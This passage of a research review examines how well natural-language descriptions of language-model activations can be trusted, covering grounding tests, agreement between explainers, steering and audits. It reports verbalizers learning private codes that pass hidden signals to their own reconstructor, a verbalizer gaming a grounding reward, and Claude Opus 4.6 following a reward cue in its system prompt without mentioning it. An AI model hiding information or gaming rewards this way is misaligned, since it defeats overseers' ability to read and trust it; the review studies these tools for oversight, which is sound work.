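Dingeto applied the measure to 1,517 specific claims that a language model picked out as salient in descriptions of web text. At a threshold of 0.05, about 32 of the claims (2.1 per cent) were grounded. The share was 4.2 per cent at 0.02 and 1.6 per cent at 0.10. Flips that carried no real signal rarely moved the score by more than 0.017, so random variation can't account for many of the claims above the thresholds. A description can therefore score 0.84 even when very few of its specific claims, taken one at a time, measurably affect the reconstruction.

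The 2 per cent is a lower bound because the test misses claims that the reconstructor uses. In a control, Dingeto added candidate topics to descriptions and ranked them by the resulting score. The ranking recovered a topic known to be in the activation only 28 per cent of the time.

The Korean kings example shows one way the test can miss a claim. The topic accounted for 70 per cent of the variation among activations and the king for 2 per cent. If the reconstructor interprets the name in its usual sense and relies on it fully, replacing the right king with the wrong one lowers the cosine from 0.849 to 0.825. With this drop of 0.024, the claim counts as grounded at the lowest threshold but not at 0.05. A fact that takes up a small part of the activation will usually fail the test, even if the description reports it faithfully.

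Repetition is another likely reason. The description of the carrot poem mentioned a rabbit in several snippets, so changing one mention would leave the others in place. This may also explain why FVE fell so much in the forum post's test, which replaced all the names, numbers and quotations in a description at once. Doing so removes the repetitions and combines many small effects. It also changes any quotation of the last token, and a new name can alter the topic. The specifics can therefore matter a lot as a group even if hardly any of them passes the test alone.

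Dingeto concludes that the missing specifics are largely absent from the activation. After correcting for chance, simple probes recovered specific facts from single activations with about 6 per cent accuracy, compared with about 18 per cent for the gist. Some facts become easier to read later in the network. For 316 false claims, Dingeto checked whether the true value was among the 50 words that the target's output stage ranked highest. It was there 0.6 per cent of the time at the layer the NLA uses and 10.1 per cent at a later layer. These probes could miss information stored in a more complicated form, but the results suggest that a better verbalizer at the same layer would recover only some of the missing details.

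Dingeto also tried to raise the share of grounded claims by training the verbalizer with a reward for grounding. Two methods raised the reward, but grounding did not improve in the separate audit. The verbalizer had learned to merge and repackage its sentences, which changed the units that the reward counted.

### False words that work as signals

With real text, nobody knows exactly what an activation contains, so Dingeto built small artificial worlds in which the facts are known. In one, every story follows a template with five blanks: a name, a place, an object, an activity and an ending. The targets were small language models trained on 120,000 such stories. Dingeto read the activation at a point after the name, place and object but before the activity and ending. The activation can't contain the activity or ending, because the target hasn't reached them yet and nothing earlier reveals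 them.

In one story, Mia is in a forest with a compass, and later she juggles and finds a bead. The verbalizer described her as being at a market with a mirror, and later painting and finding a shell. This description scored 0.94 for reconstruction.

| Detail | Truth | Description | Drop in score when flipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name | Mia | Mia | 0.01 |
| Place | forest | market | 0.10 |
| Object | compass | mirror | 0.11 |
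| Activity (after the activation) | juggle | paint | 0.14 |
| Ending (after the activation) | bead | shell | 0.00 |

The only true detail contributed almost nothing to the reconstruction, which depended on three false details, one of them about an event that the target had not yet reached. "Paint" can't have conveyed what Mia would do, so it must have carried other information about the activation. For example, the verbalizer might write "paint" whenever the activation has some property needed for reconstruction, and the reconstructor would learn the association. This is an extreme case of what Šekrst and Geld describe, in which words identify an activation without correctly explaining it.

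Such false wording appeared in all five standard training runs, three with the stories and two with a second artificial world about a marketplace. For the affected details, the share of claims that were grounded exceeded the share that were true by 0.30 to 0.80.

A false word can be grounded without being a private code if it helps in its usual sense, as "Jungjong" does in a passage about another king. To tell the two cases apart, Dingeto replaced the reconstructor with an independent one that had never trained on the outputs of the verbalizer under test. For the details that carried suspected codes, the share of grounded claims fell from 0.53–0.89 to 0.08–0.23.

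A poor independent reconstructor could also cause such a fall, but it would have weakened the grounding of the true claims too, and that grounding survived. A reconstructor trained on descriptions with different phrasing and a different order of details gave nearly the same result. The false words therefore mostly conveyed a convention between the verbalizer and its own reconstructor. The independent reconstructor used the ordinary meaning of "market", and since the story was set in a forest, changing "market" to another wrong place made little difference.

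The artificial setting probably makes codes more likely. The warm start trained the verbalizer on descriptions of whole stories, including events that the activation could not contain, so it had to guess some blanks. Those blanks could carry other information. Each blank also had only 8 to 20 possible words, chosen independently of the others, so a wrong place told an ordinary reader nothing about the rest of the story. In natural text, the ordinary meaning of a wrong but related name can help reconstruction, which makes a code less useful. Real warm starts have a milder version of the first problem, since Claude can mention details of the passage that the activation has lost.

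A test on Pythia-160M, a small model trained on real text, falls between the artificial worlds and a full NLA. With the ordinary version of the model, only 6 per cent of the words that a verbalizer claimed were in the recent text occurred there. At the lowest threshold, 48 per cent did. A private code would produce this pattern, but Dingeto measured it only with the verbalizer's own reconstructor, so the false words could have been codes or merely related to the text. The reconstructions were also poor, with an average score of 0.19.

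### Why paraphrase tests can miss private codes

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found little evidence of codes, while Dingeto found them in every standard run on artificial text. The models and texts were very different, which may fully explain the disagreement. But the two results would be compatible even for the same NLA, because a paraphrase would preserve a code that uses "market" to signal something else, just as it would preserve a swap of names. The table shows the expected result of each test for different kinds of false claim.

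| Role of the false claim | After a paraphrase | After a flip, with the verbalizer's own reconstructor | After a flip, with an independent reconstructor |
|---|---|---|---|
| The reconstructor ignores it | No change | No change | No change |
| It is related to the truth and helps in its usual sense | Little change | Score falls if the new claim is less closely related | Score falls in the same way |
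| Its exact wording is a code | Score falls | Score falls | Little change |
| Its false content is a code | Little change | Score falls | Little change |

Denamganaï looked for private codes in two of the public NLAs by swapping their reconstructors. The test used real conversations, each with one true account and several rivals in which one or two claims were false. A reconstructor turned the NLA's description and all the accounts into activations, and Denamganaï ranked the accounts by how close their activations were to the description's. Denamganaï then measured how much better the ranking was with the right description than with one from another conversation, as a share of the largest possible improvement.

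For the descriptions of Qwen2.5-7B, the gain was 17.8 per cent with the NLA's own reconstructor and 18.1 per cent with the one from Gemma-3-12B's NLA, which had never trained with the Qwen verbalizer. Gemma's reconstructor also did at least as well as Qwen's at identifying which conversation a description came from. A private code should have given Qwen's own reconstructor an advantage, but it had none in either test. In the reverse test, Gemma's reconstructor did better than Qwen's on Gemma's descriptions, at least when the true account kept its original wording. Denamganaï concludes that private conventions make one of the two NLAs harder for outsiders to read.

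This is the most relevant evidence on codes in NLAs trained on natural text, but the test is not very sensitive. Even the NLAs' own reconstructors were poor at picking out the true account, and for Qwen neither reconstructor had a significant gain once the true account was reworded. The test could easily miss a code that carried a small part of the activation. The two NLAs also come from the same release and followed the same recipe, so both could have learned the same misleading convention from the warm start, and exchanging their reconstructors would not reveal it.

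## What agreement between explainers shows

An auditor who can't check a description directly can compare it with a second one. If two explainers produce the same description, it seems less likely to be made up. *DECODE* (2026), for example, collects labels for a model component from three explainers, groups phrases with similar meanings, and counts any group with phrases from more than one explainer as "genuine convergence".

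How much agreement between explainers proves depends on what they have in common. There are four kinds of agreement involving a verbalizer, each based on a comparison that changes one thing and keeps others the same.

| Comparison | What changes | What usually stays the same |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated samples from one verbalizer | Random choices of words | The activation, the verbalizer and its training |
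| Descriptions of neighbouring tokens | The activation | The verbalizer, its training and nearly all of the text |
| Different verbalizers on one activation | The verbalizer | The activation, and often the base model and training data |
| A verbalizer and another tool | The method | The activation, and often a language model that puts the tool's result into words |

### Repeated samples from one verbalizer

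Repeated sampling has the best evidence, because researchers have tested it on the Taboo models, whose secret words are known. In *Building Better Activation Oracles*, Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026) asked an oracle for the secret word ten times and kept an answer only if at least 80 per cent of the samples agreed. Accuracy rose from 46.6 to 94.3 per cent, but only 19.4 per cent of cases passed the filter. By these figures, the filter discarded more than half of the correct answers.

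Torrielli, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech (2026), in *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles*, tested whether agreement between samples indicates a correct answer. They asked four oracles 6,000 questions each, sampled twenty answers per question, and measured confidence as the share of samples that gave the most common answer. Correct answers had higher agreement than incorrect ones 72 to 89 per cent of the time, depending on the oracle, compared with 50 per cent expected by chance.

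However, 80 per cent agreement does not mean an 80 per cent chance of being right, because a lower sampling temperature makes the samples more alike without making them more accurate. For one oracle, lowering the temperature from 1.0 to 0.3 left accuracy at about 23 per cent but widened the average gap between agreement and accuracy from 15 to 48 percentage points. The best temperature differed between oracles, and Torrielli and colleagues needed a few secret words with known answers to find it.

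The Taboo task may also make the method look better than it is. When these oracles failed, they nearly always produced a generic word such as "secret" or "password", or nothing, which an auditor could spot without resampling. A plausible wrong answer, such as the wrong king or university, is harder to spot. Disagreement is also an imperfect guide, because even when none of the twenty samples named the secret word, the oracle picked it from a list of twenty words about one time in four.

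Bauer and colleagues suggest training future oracles on topics that recur across many NLA descriptions of the same activation. This would remove errors that vary from sample to sample, but it would also train the oracle to repeat the NLA's consistent mistakes. An auditor who didn't know how the oracle was trained might then take their agreement on those mistakes as confirmation.

### Claims that recur across tokens

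Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested whether claims that recur at several tokens are more trustworthy. They ran the NLA for Claude Opus 4.6 on the last ten tokens of each text and counted how many earlier descriptions repeated each claim made at the final token. Claims that recurred were more often true of the text.

This is real evidence, since the researchers checked the claims against the passages. It also fits how verbalizers go wrong. The NLA that produced three different names for one singer apparently produced a new guess each time, and such guesses should rarely recur.

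But claims that recur may be true more often partly because many of them are about themes. A passage about Korean history is still about Korean history nine tokens later, so claims about its theme will recur, and these are also the claims most likely to be true. A fairer test would compare claims of the same kind, for example by checking whether names that recur are correct more often than names that appear once. Neighbouring activations also share most of their content, because attention carries the same information forward. If the verbalizer tends to write "Jungjong" whenever an activation suggests the Joseon court, it may well do so at all ten tokens.

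Counting how often a verbalizer mentions alternatives helps to rule out the possibility that it mentions a topic out of habit. Early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in another language, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues examined five of these conversations, each with a different language. The verbalizer's descriptions mentioned the language of the coming reply persistently and well before the switch, but almost never mentioned other foreign languages. A verbalizer that brought up foreign languages indiscriminately would have mentioned the others more often.

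Recurrence is less useful for facts that appear in only one place. Bazzani and Mossing averaged the activations over a window of tokens before describing them, which favours whatever the tokens share. As the window widened, the descriptions named a Taboo model's secret word less often, because the word showed up mainly at the start of the reply. The descriptions revealed an invented fact more often as the window widened, until it grew longer than the invented passage.

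### Agreement with sparse autoencoders

Each learned component of a sparse autoencoder, called a feature, tends to respond to one recognizable topic or pattern. The autoencoder doesn't write free descriptions, so it can't invent a quotation as a verbalizer can. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked whether the active features supported the NLA's descriptions and found "strong agreement", even though many of the descriptions' specific claims were false.

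These findings are compatible because features tend to be much broader than the claims. For example, an active feature for Korean history fits equally well with the claims that the passage concerns the Joseon dynasty, names King Jungjong, or cites the royal annals, even if only the first is true. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that this difference in specificity makes the agreement hard to measure. Agreement supports the theme of a description, which was already its most reliable part, but provides little evidence for the details.

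The features' labels can also be wrong, since language models often write them after reading passages in which the feature is active. Li, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, describe a feature that responds to phrases such as "rather than" but had a label about computational and algorithmic terms. Their trained explainer correctly described it as marking comparisons and contrasts. In 100 cases where a judging model found no similarity between the explainer's description and the existing label, they judged the label to be at fault in about 44 per cent and found a clear error by the explainer in about 28 per cent. Disagreement with a feature's label is therefore weak evidence that a description is wrong.

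Agreement is more informative when the claim is narrow enough for the other tool to contradict it. In one of Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' cases, Claude Opus 4.6 had to solve an arithmetic problem with a tool that the researchers had rigged to return 492 instead of the correct answer, 491. Claude reported 491 without mentioning the discrepancy. The NLA descriptions suggested that it had worked out the answer before using the tool. The researchers then used an attribution graph, which estimates how much each feature contributes to an output. A feature for numbers ending in 91 was active from the original problem onwards, and it outweighed a feature for numbers ending in 92 that came from the tool's result. The graph could have contradicted the NLA descriptions, and it concerns what the activations do as well as what they contain. The agreement would be stronger evidence if the people who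 read the graph had not already seen those descriptions.

### Why different explainers can make the same mistake

An activation oracle and an NLA for the same target usually both start as copies of it, and the same outside model may have written their training text. For example, Bauer and colleagues trained oracles for Qwen3-8B on questions and answers by Claude Sonnet 4.6, which also wrote the warm-start analyses for Bazzani and Mossing's NLA for Qwen3-8B. An auditor who found that these two agreed would be comparing two training methods, but both were applied to the same base model and used text written by the same outside model.

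Even explainers without a common origin have learned many of the same facts, so they may fill in information missing from an activation with the same famous example, such as the royal annals for a passage about Joseon history. They also have access to much of the same text, so if they rely on text inversion, they will tend to produce the same answers whether or not the target model made the same inferences.

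Explainers agree even more easily when their claims are vague. Bazzani and Mossing's vaguer NLA, for example, wrote phrases such as "likely university setting". Two explainers that both write such phrases will often agree and often be right, but their agreement gives little information about the particular activation.

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared the answers that hundreds of models gave to multiple-choice questions. They counted how often two models picked the same wrong answer on questions that both got wrong.

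| Set of answers | Models | Same wrong answer | Expected if wrong answers were random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helm leaderboard | 71 | 60% | 33% |
| HuggingFace leaderboard | 349 | 42% | 13% |

On the HuggingFace data, a shared developer raised the rate by about 7 percentage points and a shared architecture by about 8. More accurate models also shared more errors, even when their developers and architectures differed. Kim and colleagues note that Goel and colleagues (2025), using a different measure, also found that more capable models make more similar mistakes. On Helm, a model from Google and one from the company Writer chose the same wrong answer 99.9 per cent of the time, although Kim and colleagues know of no public link between them.

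Large groups of models can also agree on wrong answers. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) examines 160 questions that all 37 tested models got wrong. If the models had chosen at random among the nine wrong answers, about 23 per cent of them should have picked the most popular one. The actual share ranged from about 23 to 100 per cent, so on some questions all 37 models gave the same wrong answer.

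Some of this overlap probably arises because certain wrong answers are more plausible than others, which would be true even for models with nothing in common. A shared mistake is just as misleading to an auditor whether it comes from a plausible wrong answer or from something the models have in common. The percentages don't apply to verbalizers, which write free text and can be wrong in many more ways.

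Shared errors also affect the models that grade descriptions. Kim and colleagues used one model's answers to mark another's. The judge overrated models less accurate than itself because it marked their answers as correct whenever they shared its mistakes. The effect was especially strong for models from the same developer. Several accuracy figures for NLAs come from Claude models judging verbalizers that learned from Claude's analyses. The judge can see the passage, which should limit the problem, but a judge from another developer would be a useful check.

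### How a few shared guesses change the odds

An illustrative calculation shows how sensitive agreement is to shared errors. Suppose three explainers each generate a name for the king a passage is about. Each is right 24 per cent of the time, the rate for specific details in the Opus 4.6 descriptions. Each wrong answer is one of 20 equally likely names.

If the explainers err independently, the chance that all three are right is

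0.24³ = 0.0138

For all three to agree on a wrong name, all must be wrong, and the second and third must each happen to match the first:

0.76³ × (1/20)² = 0.0011

When the three agree, the chance that they are right is therefore

0.0138 / (0.0138 + 0.0011) = 0.93

Three unreliable explainers thus become a reliable source on the rare occasions when they agree, which is about 1.5 per cent of the time.

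Now suppose that in a share s of cases all three repeat one common guess, which is also right 24 per cent of the time. In the remaining cases they err independently as before. The chance that a unanimous answer is right becomes

(0.24s + 0.0138(1 − s)) / (s + 0.0149(1 − s))

For s = 0.1, the numerator is 0.0240 + 0.0124 = 0.0364 and the denominator is 0.1000 + 0.0134 = 0.1134, so the ratio is 0.32. For s = 0.5, the ratio is 0.1269 / 0.5075 = 0.25.

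| Cases with a shared guess | How often all three agree | How often they are right when they agree |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.5% | 93% |
| 1% | 2.5% | 65% |
| 10% | 11% | 32% |
| 50% | 51% | 25% |

The explainers rarely agree independently, so when they share a guess in a tenth of cases, those cases produce 88 per cent of the unanimous answers. Each explainer is still right 24 per cent of the time in every row, so measuring each one's accuracy separately would not reveal the problem, but measuring how often they agree would. Independent explainers with this accuracy would agree about 1.5 per cent of the time. If explainers agree far more often than that, they are probably sharing guesses.

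A fourth explainer with the same tendencies would not help, because it would repeat the guess. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026) proposes a reliability score for explanations of ordinary classifiers, based on how well the explanations from several models agree. In its test, explanations with high scores had an 89 per cent chance of agreeing with those of a further model, compared with 34 per cent for those with low scores. The score therefore predicts further agreement, which is useful for judging stability, but it does not establish whether the explanations are true.

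### The best explainers may be the least independent

One remedy is to use explainers that are as different as possible, but these may be worse at describing activations. Li, Guo and colleagues trained several models to describe features of Llama-3.1-8B, then tested them on its full activations. A separate model used each description to predict how similar Llama's activations in new text would be to the one described. The score is the correlation between the predicted and actual similarities, multiplied by 100.

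| Explainer | Similarity of its activations to the target's | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, the target itself | Identical before training | 49.7 |
| Llama-3-8B | 97% | 49.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 85% | 46.9 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 21% | 33.8 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.1% | 21.1 |

The explainers whose activations most resembled the target's did best, and the 70-billion-parameter Llama did worse than the small ones. Li, Guo and colleagues use the term "privileged access" for a model's ability to learn to explain itself better than other models can. This suggests a trade-off for anyone relying on agreement between explainers, because the models that explain a target best are also the most likely to share its knowledge and its mistakes.

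The trade-off may be less severe than the table suggests, because an explainer can resemble its target in two ways, in its coordinate system and in how it processes information. The 500th number in a Llama activation has no particular relation to the 500th number in a Qwen activation, so an unrelated explainer needs a translation between the two. The 70-billion-parameter model scored only 12.6 when its translation layer started from random values, but 33.8 when the researchers first trained that layer to match the two models' activations. The large model had the same knowledge in both cases, so better translation can improve an explainer without making it process information more like the target.

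The other kind is knowledge, and here the advantage of a close relative is more suspect. In another experiment, Li, Guo and colleagues replaced some of Qwen3-8B's activations while it answered a factual question, and trained explainers to predict its answer. A copy of Qwen was exactly right 64.0 per cent of the time and a copy of Llama 54.1 per cent. A copy of Qwen trained without the replacement activation was still exactly right 59.9 per cent of the time, which preserves more than half of Qwen's lead over Llama. The likely reason is that a copy of Qwen tends to give the same answers as Qwen.

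How well a model explains a target also depends on more than how closely it resembles that target. When the target was Gemma-2-9B, its instruction-trained version scored 57 at explaining held-out features, compared with 43 for a copy of the target and 34 for an unrelated Llama model.

### Verbalizers from other model families

Li and colleagues had little success training Ministral to read Llama's activations, but *Universal Activation Verbalizer* (2026) reports much better results across model families with a separate translation module, called an adapter. The adapter turns an activation into a short series of input vectors that the verbalizer can process as if they were words. In the first stage of training, the adapter learns to convert activations so that an unmodified verbalizer can reproduce the original text. In the second, the adapter and the verbalizer learn together to answer questions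 about that text.

With this method, Qwen3-4B read the activations of Llama-3.1-8B almost as well as Llama did. Qwen scored 0.274 and Llama 0.286 on a measure of word overlap with the reference answers. The gap was somewhat wider for questions about specific facts, where Qwen scored 0.265 and Llama 0.295. An explainer therefore does not need to be closely related to the target model, at least for recovering what a text says.

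The results don't show that Qwen could detect anything in Llama's activations that was absent from the text, because the first stage is direct training in text inversion and the questions concern short passages that Llama had just processed. Both verbalizers also learned from the same questions and answers. If they agreed, the agreement could still come from the training data or the passage, even though their base models differ.

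### How much two explainers actually share

Nobody appears to have measured how often two activation explainers make the same false claim about the same activation, which is the figure that the calculation above depends on. The closest direct test is by Denamganaï, who compared an NLA for Gemma-3-12B with an activation oracle that had received a single general request for a description. A language model split each description into short concepts and graded whether the other description supported them. Because any two descriptions of conversations will overlap a little, Denamganaï also graded each description against one of a different conversation, and used the result as a floor:

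gain = (overlap − floor) / (1 − floor)

The gain is 0 per cent if two descriptions of the same activation overlap no more than mismatched ones, and 100 per cent if they overlap completely. It was 25 per cent for the oracle's concepts and 14 per cent for the NLA's, so the two explainers' descriptions overlapped more than mismatched ones, but not by much. The NLA's description did not support 71 per cent of the oracle's concepts, and the oracle's answer did not support 84 per cent of the NLA's. The second figure is higher partly because the NLA's descriptions were longer, with about 12 concepts on average compared with about 4 for the oracle's.

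Both explainers could be accurate despite such low overlap. In the first conversations Denamganaï inspected, the oracle described what the conversation was about, while the NLA described the format and plan of the coming reply. Even when both explanations came from the same oracle, given activations from two different layers, they overlapped about as little as the oracle's and the NLA's did.

The test measured how much the explainers agreed, but not whether the concepts they agreed on were more often true. The same data could help answer that question if a judge who could see the conversations checked the shared and unshared concepts separately. Comparing only concepts of similar specificity would keep broad themes from skewing the result.

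### Controls that make agreement informative

One control is to choose explainers with different base models, different authors for the training text and different source documents. Changing only one of these leaves the others as possible sources of shared mistakes. To check whether the explainers err differently, researchers can run them on cases with known answers, such as secret words, and count how often their wrong answers coincide, as Kim and colleagues did for multiple-choice questions.

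Another is to measure agreement on mismatched activations, as Denamganaï did. Suppose one explainer's description supports 40 per cent of another's claims about the same activation and 30 per cent of the other's claims about a different activation. The gain is (0.40 − 0.30) / (1 − 0.30), or 14 per cent. The size of the gain depends on how the mismatched activations are chosen. If one comes from a Korean chronicle and the other from a cookery blog, recognizing the topic is enough to produce a large gain. If both come from Korean chronicles, the explainers have to agree on something more specific to produce one.

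Comparisons with mismatched activations reveal habits and vague wording, but not guesses based on the passage itself. To find those guesses, researchers can give several language models the passage without any activation, ask for descriptions in the same format, and count how often the models agree. If these models also predict a rabbit from the line about the carrot, agreement among three verbalizers on "rabbit" is only weak evidence about the activation. Agreement on "moon" after a neutral prompt to a Taboo model would be much stronger evidence, because no text-only model would guess the moon from the prompt.

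The guessers' answers can also reveal assumptions that the verbalizers might share. For example, the PersonaQA model had learned that Mohammad Aziz comes from France, but text-only guessers would probably agree on Pakistan, and a panel of verbalizers might too. If the guessers make the same claim as the verbalizers, it can still be true of the activation, but the verbalizers' agreement is no reason to believe it.

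## Tests against the model's behaviour and use in audits

Several explainers can agree on a false description, but the target model's behaviour can contradict it. If a description of what an activation does is correct, researchers should be able to use it to change the model's output, or to predict how the output will change when the prompt changes.

### Steering with an edited description

In the experiment that turned a rhyme on "rabbit" into one on "mouse", Fraser-Taliente and colleagues scaled the difference Δ between the two rebuilt activations before adding it, which changed the target's activation h to

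h + α · ‖h‖ · Δ / ‖Δ‖

The strength α is the length of the added vector relative to that of the activation. Claude Opus 4.6 stopped rhyming on "rabbit" at strengths of 0.5 and above. Adding a vector this long can damage the text, and some of the verses became incoherent, including one that ended with "that of a mouse in a house of a cat".

The researchers also replaced the whole activation with the one rebuilt from the edited description. This had no effect on Opus 4.6. On the older Claude Haiku 3.5, it consistently produced "mouse" when they used an NLA for the layer where earlier research had located the plan for the rhyme. The plan in Opus may matter more at a different layer, be spread over several tokens, or be reconstructed poorly.

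In the couplet experiment, the edit introduced the word that the model then wrote, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues ran a second experiment in which the edited word was not the expected output. They asked Opus 4.6 for a random odd number, but its system prompt (the standing instructions that come before a conversation) included a line of code that assigned a reward to even numbers. Opus always gave an odd number without that line, but with it almost always gave an even one and never mentioned the reward. The descriptions mentioned both the reward and a suspicion that this was a test.

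The researchers then changed "reward" to "penalty" in descriptions of the activation at the end of the code. They averaged the differences over five descriptions and added the average at that one token. Odd answers became more common, and adding a random vector had a smaller effect.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues see this as evidence that the description captures the model's "latent belief about the situation". Šekrst and Geld suggest a weaker reading, in which the added vector works like telling the model in the prompt that even numbers carry a penalty. The model would respond to such a statement whether the altered state was a belief, a representation of its instructions or a leaning towards a certain answer. The edited token also comes just after the code, so the verbalizer could have learned about the reward by recovering that code. The experiment therefore links the activation to the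 answer but does not show that the verbalizer found anything hidden.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues call the model's behaviour in this set-up "brittle", because it depends on the size of the reward and even on small numerical differences in the computation. The behaviour also did not appear to replicate on the version of the model available to outside developers.

Neither experiment tested whether an unrelated edit would have worked as well. Researchers studying mathematical mistakes did test this. They asked Gemma-3-27B for the smallest n for which 2ⁿ − 1 and 2ⁿ + 1 are both composite (not prime). The answer is 6, but Gemma answered 561. The description of its activation just before the answer mentioned Carmichael numbers, a kind of composite number of which 561 is the smallest. When the researchers edited this mistake out of the description and steered with the difference, Gemma answered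 6.

This result supports the description less strongly than it appears to. The researchers also tried steering on 65 problems that seemed good candidates for it. Using each problem's own edit corrected 11 of the 65 answers, while using an edit from a randomly chosen other problem corrected 10. Disturbing the activation was apparently enough to correct some wrong answers, whatever the edited description said.

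Edits to descriptions from one solution can also change the model's behaviour on other problems. Vitenko (2026), in *VERS*, trained an NLA for the small model Qwen3-1.7B and found 35 positions in one solution where the model was about to recheck its work, using words such as "Wait" or "But". The final paragraph of each position's description predicts the next words. Vitenko replaced it with a fixed text saying that the solution would continue, then averaged the 35 resulting differences to get a single direction. Adding this direction at paragraph breaks in other problems cut the number of tokens by 45.8 per cent on 1,319 school mathematics questions and reduced accuracy by 0.82 percentage points. On competition problems, accuracy fell by 3 to 7 percentage points.

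This success provides little support for the original descriptions. One description correctly reported that the model had found a contradiction but quoted a sentence that was not in the solution. Vitenko did not test whether a generic hand-written text would work as well as the verbalizer's descriptions. The wording of an edit also did not reliably predict its effect. Subtracting the direction made the model question itself more often, but a direction derived from edits that predicted doubt did not have this effect.

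Steering can therefore succeed even when reconstruction is poor. Vitenko's NLA had an FVE of 0.63 on web pages and chats but only 0.30 on the kind of reasoning that the method steers. Conversely, a close match between activations may not be enough to reproduce a behaviour. *Interpreting Model Reasoning through Behavioral Counterfactuals* (2026) reports this from edits that made a model's activations match those it would have had with a different prompt. Training the edits to match the model's outputs worked better.

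### Predicting the effect of a misleading hint

A description can also be useful without steering if it helps someone predict what the model would have done in other circumstances. Bazzani and Mossing tested this with misleading hints. They gave 31 multiple-choice questions to Qwen3-8B. In the first 30, a black square marked the correct option, but in the last it marked a wrong one. When Qwen answered the last question wrongly, they asked it again without the square. If the answer changed, the hint had influenced Qwen. A judge model then had to decide whether it had, using the NLA's description of the activation at the last square.

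In an earlier test, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also used marked options, but they checked only whether the descriptions revealed that the marks were on correct answers. Reading the descriptions is enough to determine that, but not to determine what Qwen would have done without the hint, the question Bazzani and Mossing ask.

Scores on the hint test stopped improving after the first 100 rounds of reconstruction training. None of the team's changes to the method helped much, although they improved most other scores. Bazzani and Mossing suggest that a single activation may contain little information about what the model would do under other conditions. They base this partly on a larger study that found no benefit from NLAs.

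### Predicting the effects of other changes to a prompt

That larger study, *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026), looked for odd behaviour in ordinary conversations instead of training it into a model. All four authors had worked on activation oracles and three had worked on NLAs, so they had no obvious motive to find these tools unhelpful.

Claude Opus 4.6 read 30 responses to each prompt, picked out unexpected behaviour and tested possible causes by editing the prompt. In one case, Gemma-3-27B explained a short function called randomNum and gave the wrong output range in 26 of 30 responses. The function's inputs were named "max" and "min", which suggested the wrong range. After Claude renamed them "a" and "b", Gemma made the mistake in only 1 of 30 responses.

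Karvonen and colleagues turned these experiments into claims that a particular edit would change how often the behaviour occurred by at least 30 percentage points. They used only clear cases, in which the edit had changed the rate by at least 50 points for true claims and at most 15 for false ones. The false claims were still plausible, because Claude had chosen to test them.

A second model then estimated the probability that each claim was true. In the baseline it saw only the conversation and the claim. In the other conditions it could also send up to five requests to an activation oracle, an NLA or a sparse autoencoder. The table gives the AUC for 1,294 claims about Gemma (0.5 is chance).

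| Information available | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation only | 0.814 | 0.819 | 0.793 |
| With activation oracle | 0.810 | 0.810 | 0.784 |
| With NLA | 0.808 | 0.812 | 0.654 |
| With sparse autoencoder | 0.812 | 0.809 | 0.746 |

No tool improved any model's predictions, and the NLA made Gemini's much worse. Karvonen and colleagues varied the number of requests and the number of tokens per request, but the changes in Opus's score stayed between −0.012 and +0.004. The result was the same when Qwen3-8B was the target.

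The NLA's descriptions usually mentioned both the feature that the edit would change and the behaviour, but almost never linked them. Among 479 claims for which the edit changed the behaviour, a judge found an explicit causal statement for only three. Weaker clues appeared for 47 per cent of true claims and 30 per cent of false ones. But they mostly repeated what the conversation already showed, and adding them to the baseline prediction raised the AUC by only 0.001.

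Opus did use the descriptions, and they sometimes improved its estimates. In one case, Gemma had recommended MiniLM for a chatbot, although MiniLM cannot generate text. Opus estimated the probability that Gemma would change its recommendation if the prompt said the chatbot must reply in natural language. The descriptions contained no sign that Gemma distinguished models that generate text from those that don't, so Opus correctly lowered its estimate from 0.50 to 0.25.

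In another case the descriptions misled Opus. A user asked what goals streamers set on Twitch, a video site, and Gemma looked up a channel called "xqc", a name it had copied from the default setting of an unrelated tool. The descriptions at that token referred to famous streamers, and xqc happens to be one, so Opus wrongly concluded that changing the default would make no difference.

Overall, the NLA made Opus more likely to predict that an edit would have no effect. Opus's accuracy rose from 74 to 81 per cent on claims where the edit had no effect, but fell from 73 to 63 per cent on claims where it did.

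This is good evidence that the public tools add little when the cause of a behaviour is visible in the prompt. It is weaker evidence about Claude's own NLAs, which Karvonen and colleagues did not test. The public NLA for Gemma-3-27B is often wrong even about the text. Nobody knows how high a score is possible, since some edits may have effects that cannot be predicted without trying them.

The Taboo models' secret word appears nowhere in the prompt, so an auditor can look for any concept that seems out of place. An ordinary mistake, by contrast, usually comes from one of many things in the prompt, and the auditor needs to know which one. The link between that cause and the model's behaviour may lie in the weights rather than in any single activation, or an activation may contain it but current tools miss it.

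### Unspoken reasoning in mathematics

The researchers who steered Gemma away from 561 were testing whether descriptions reveal reasoning that a model does not write down. They gave about 900 competition problems to three open models with public NLAs and required an immediate answer, so any reasoning had to happen internally. The verbalizer described the activation at the last token before the answer. Claude Opus 4.7 graded whether the description revealed the answer and a plausible way of reaching it.

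The table shows the results for the 123 easiest problems. Gemma-3-27B and Llama-3.3-70B each answered 45 of these correctly.

| The description… | Gemma, right answers | Gemma, wrong answers | Llama, right answers | Llama, wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mentions the model's answer | 84% | 47% | 78% | 38% |
| Singles that answer out | 42% | 0% | 44% | 10% |
| Hints at reasoning that could lead to it | 76% | 14% | 60% | 21% |
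| Resembles a chain of reasoning | 16% | 1% | 16% | 0% |

The descriptions were much more informative when a model answered correctly. Perhaps the models reasoned their way to the right answers and guessed on the rest. Alternatively, the verbalizer may have recovered the problem and the likely answer, then invented a method to connect them. Inventing a method would also be easier for right answers, because often no sensible method leads to a wrong one.

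Several results make invention hard to rule out. The researchers gave Claude Sonnet 4.6 the problems without the activations and asked it to imitate the descriptions. A single imitation usually reconstructed the activation less well than the real description, but the best of ten reconstructed it equally well. The NLAs were also too imprecise to follow small differences between problems. When the researchers varied the price in a question about cans of soup, all three NLAs reconstructed the variants' activations less accurately than a baseline that always predicted their average activation. Despite this error, Gemma's NLA did capture some of the differences.

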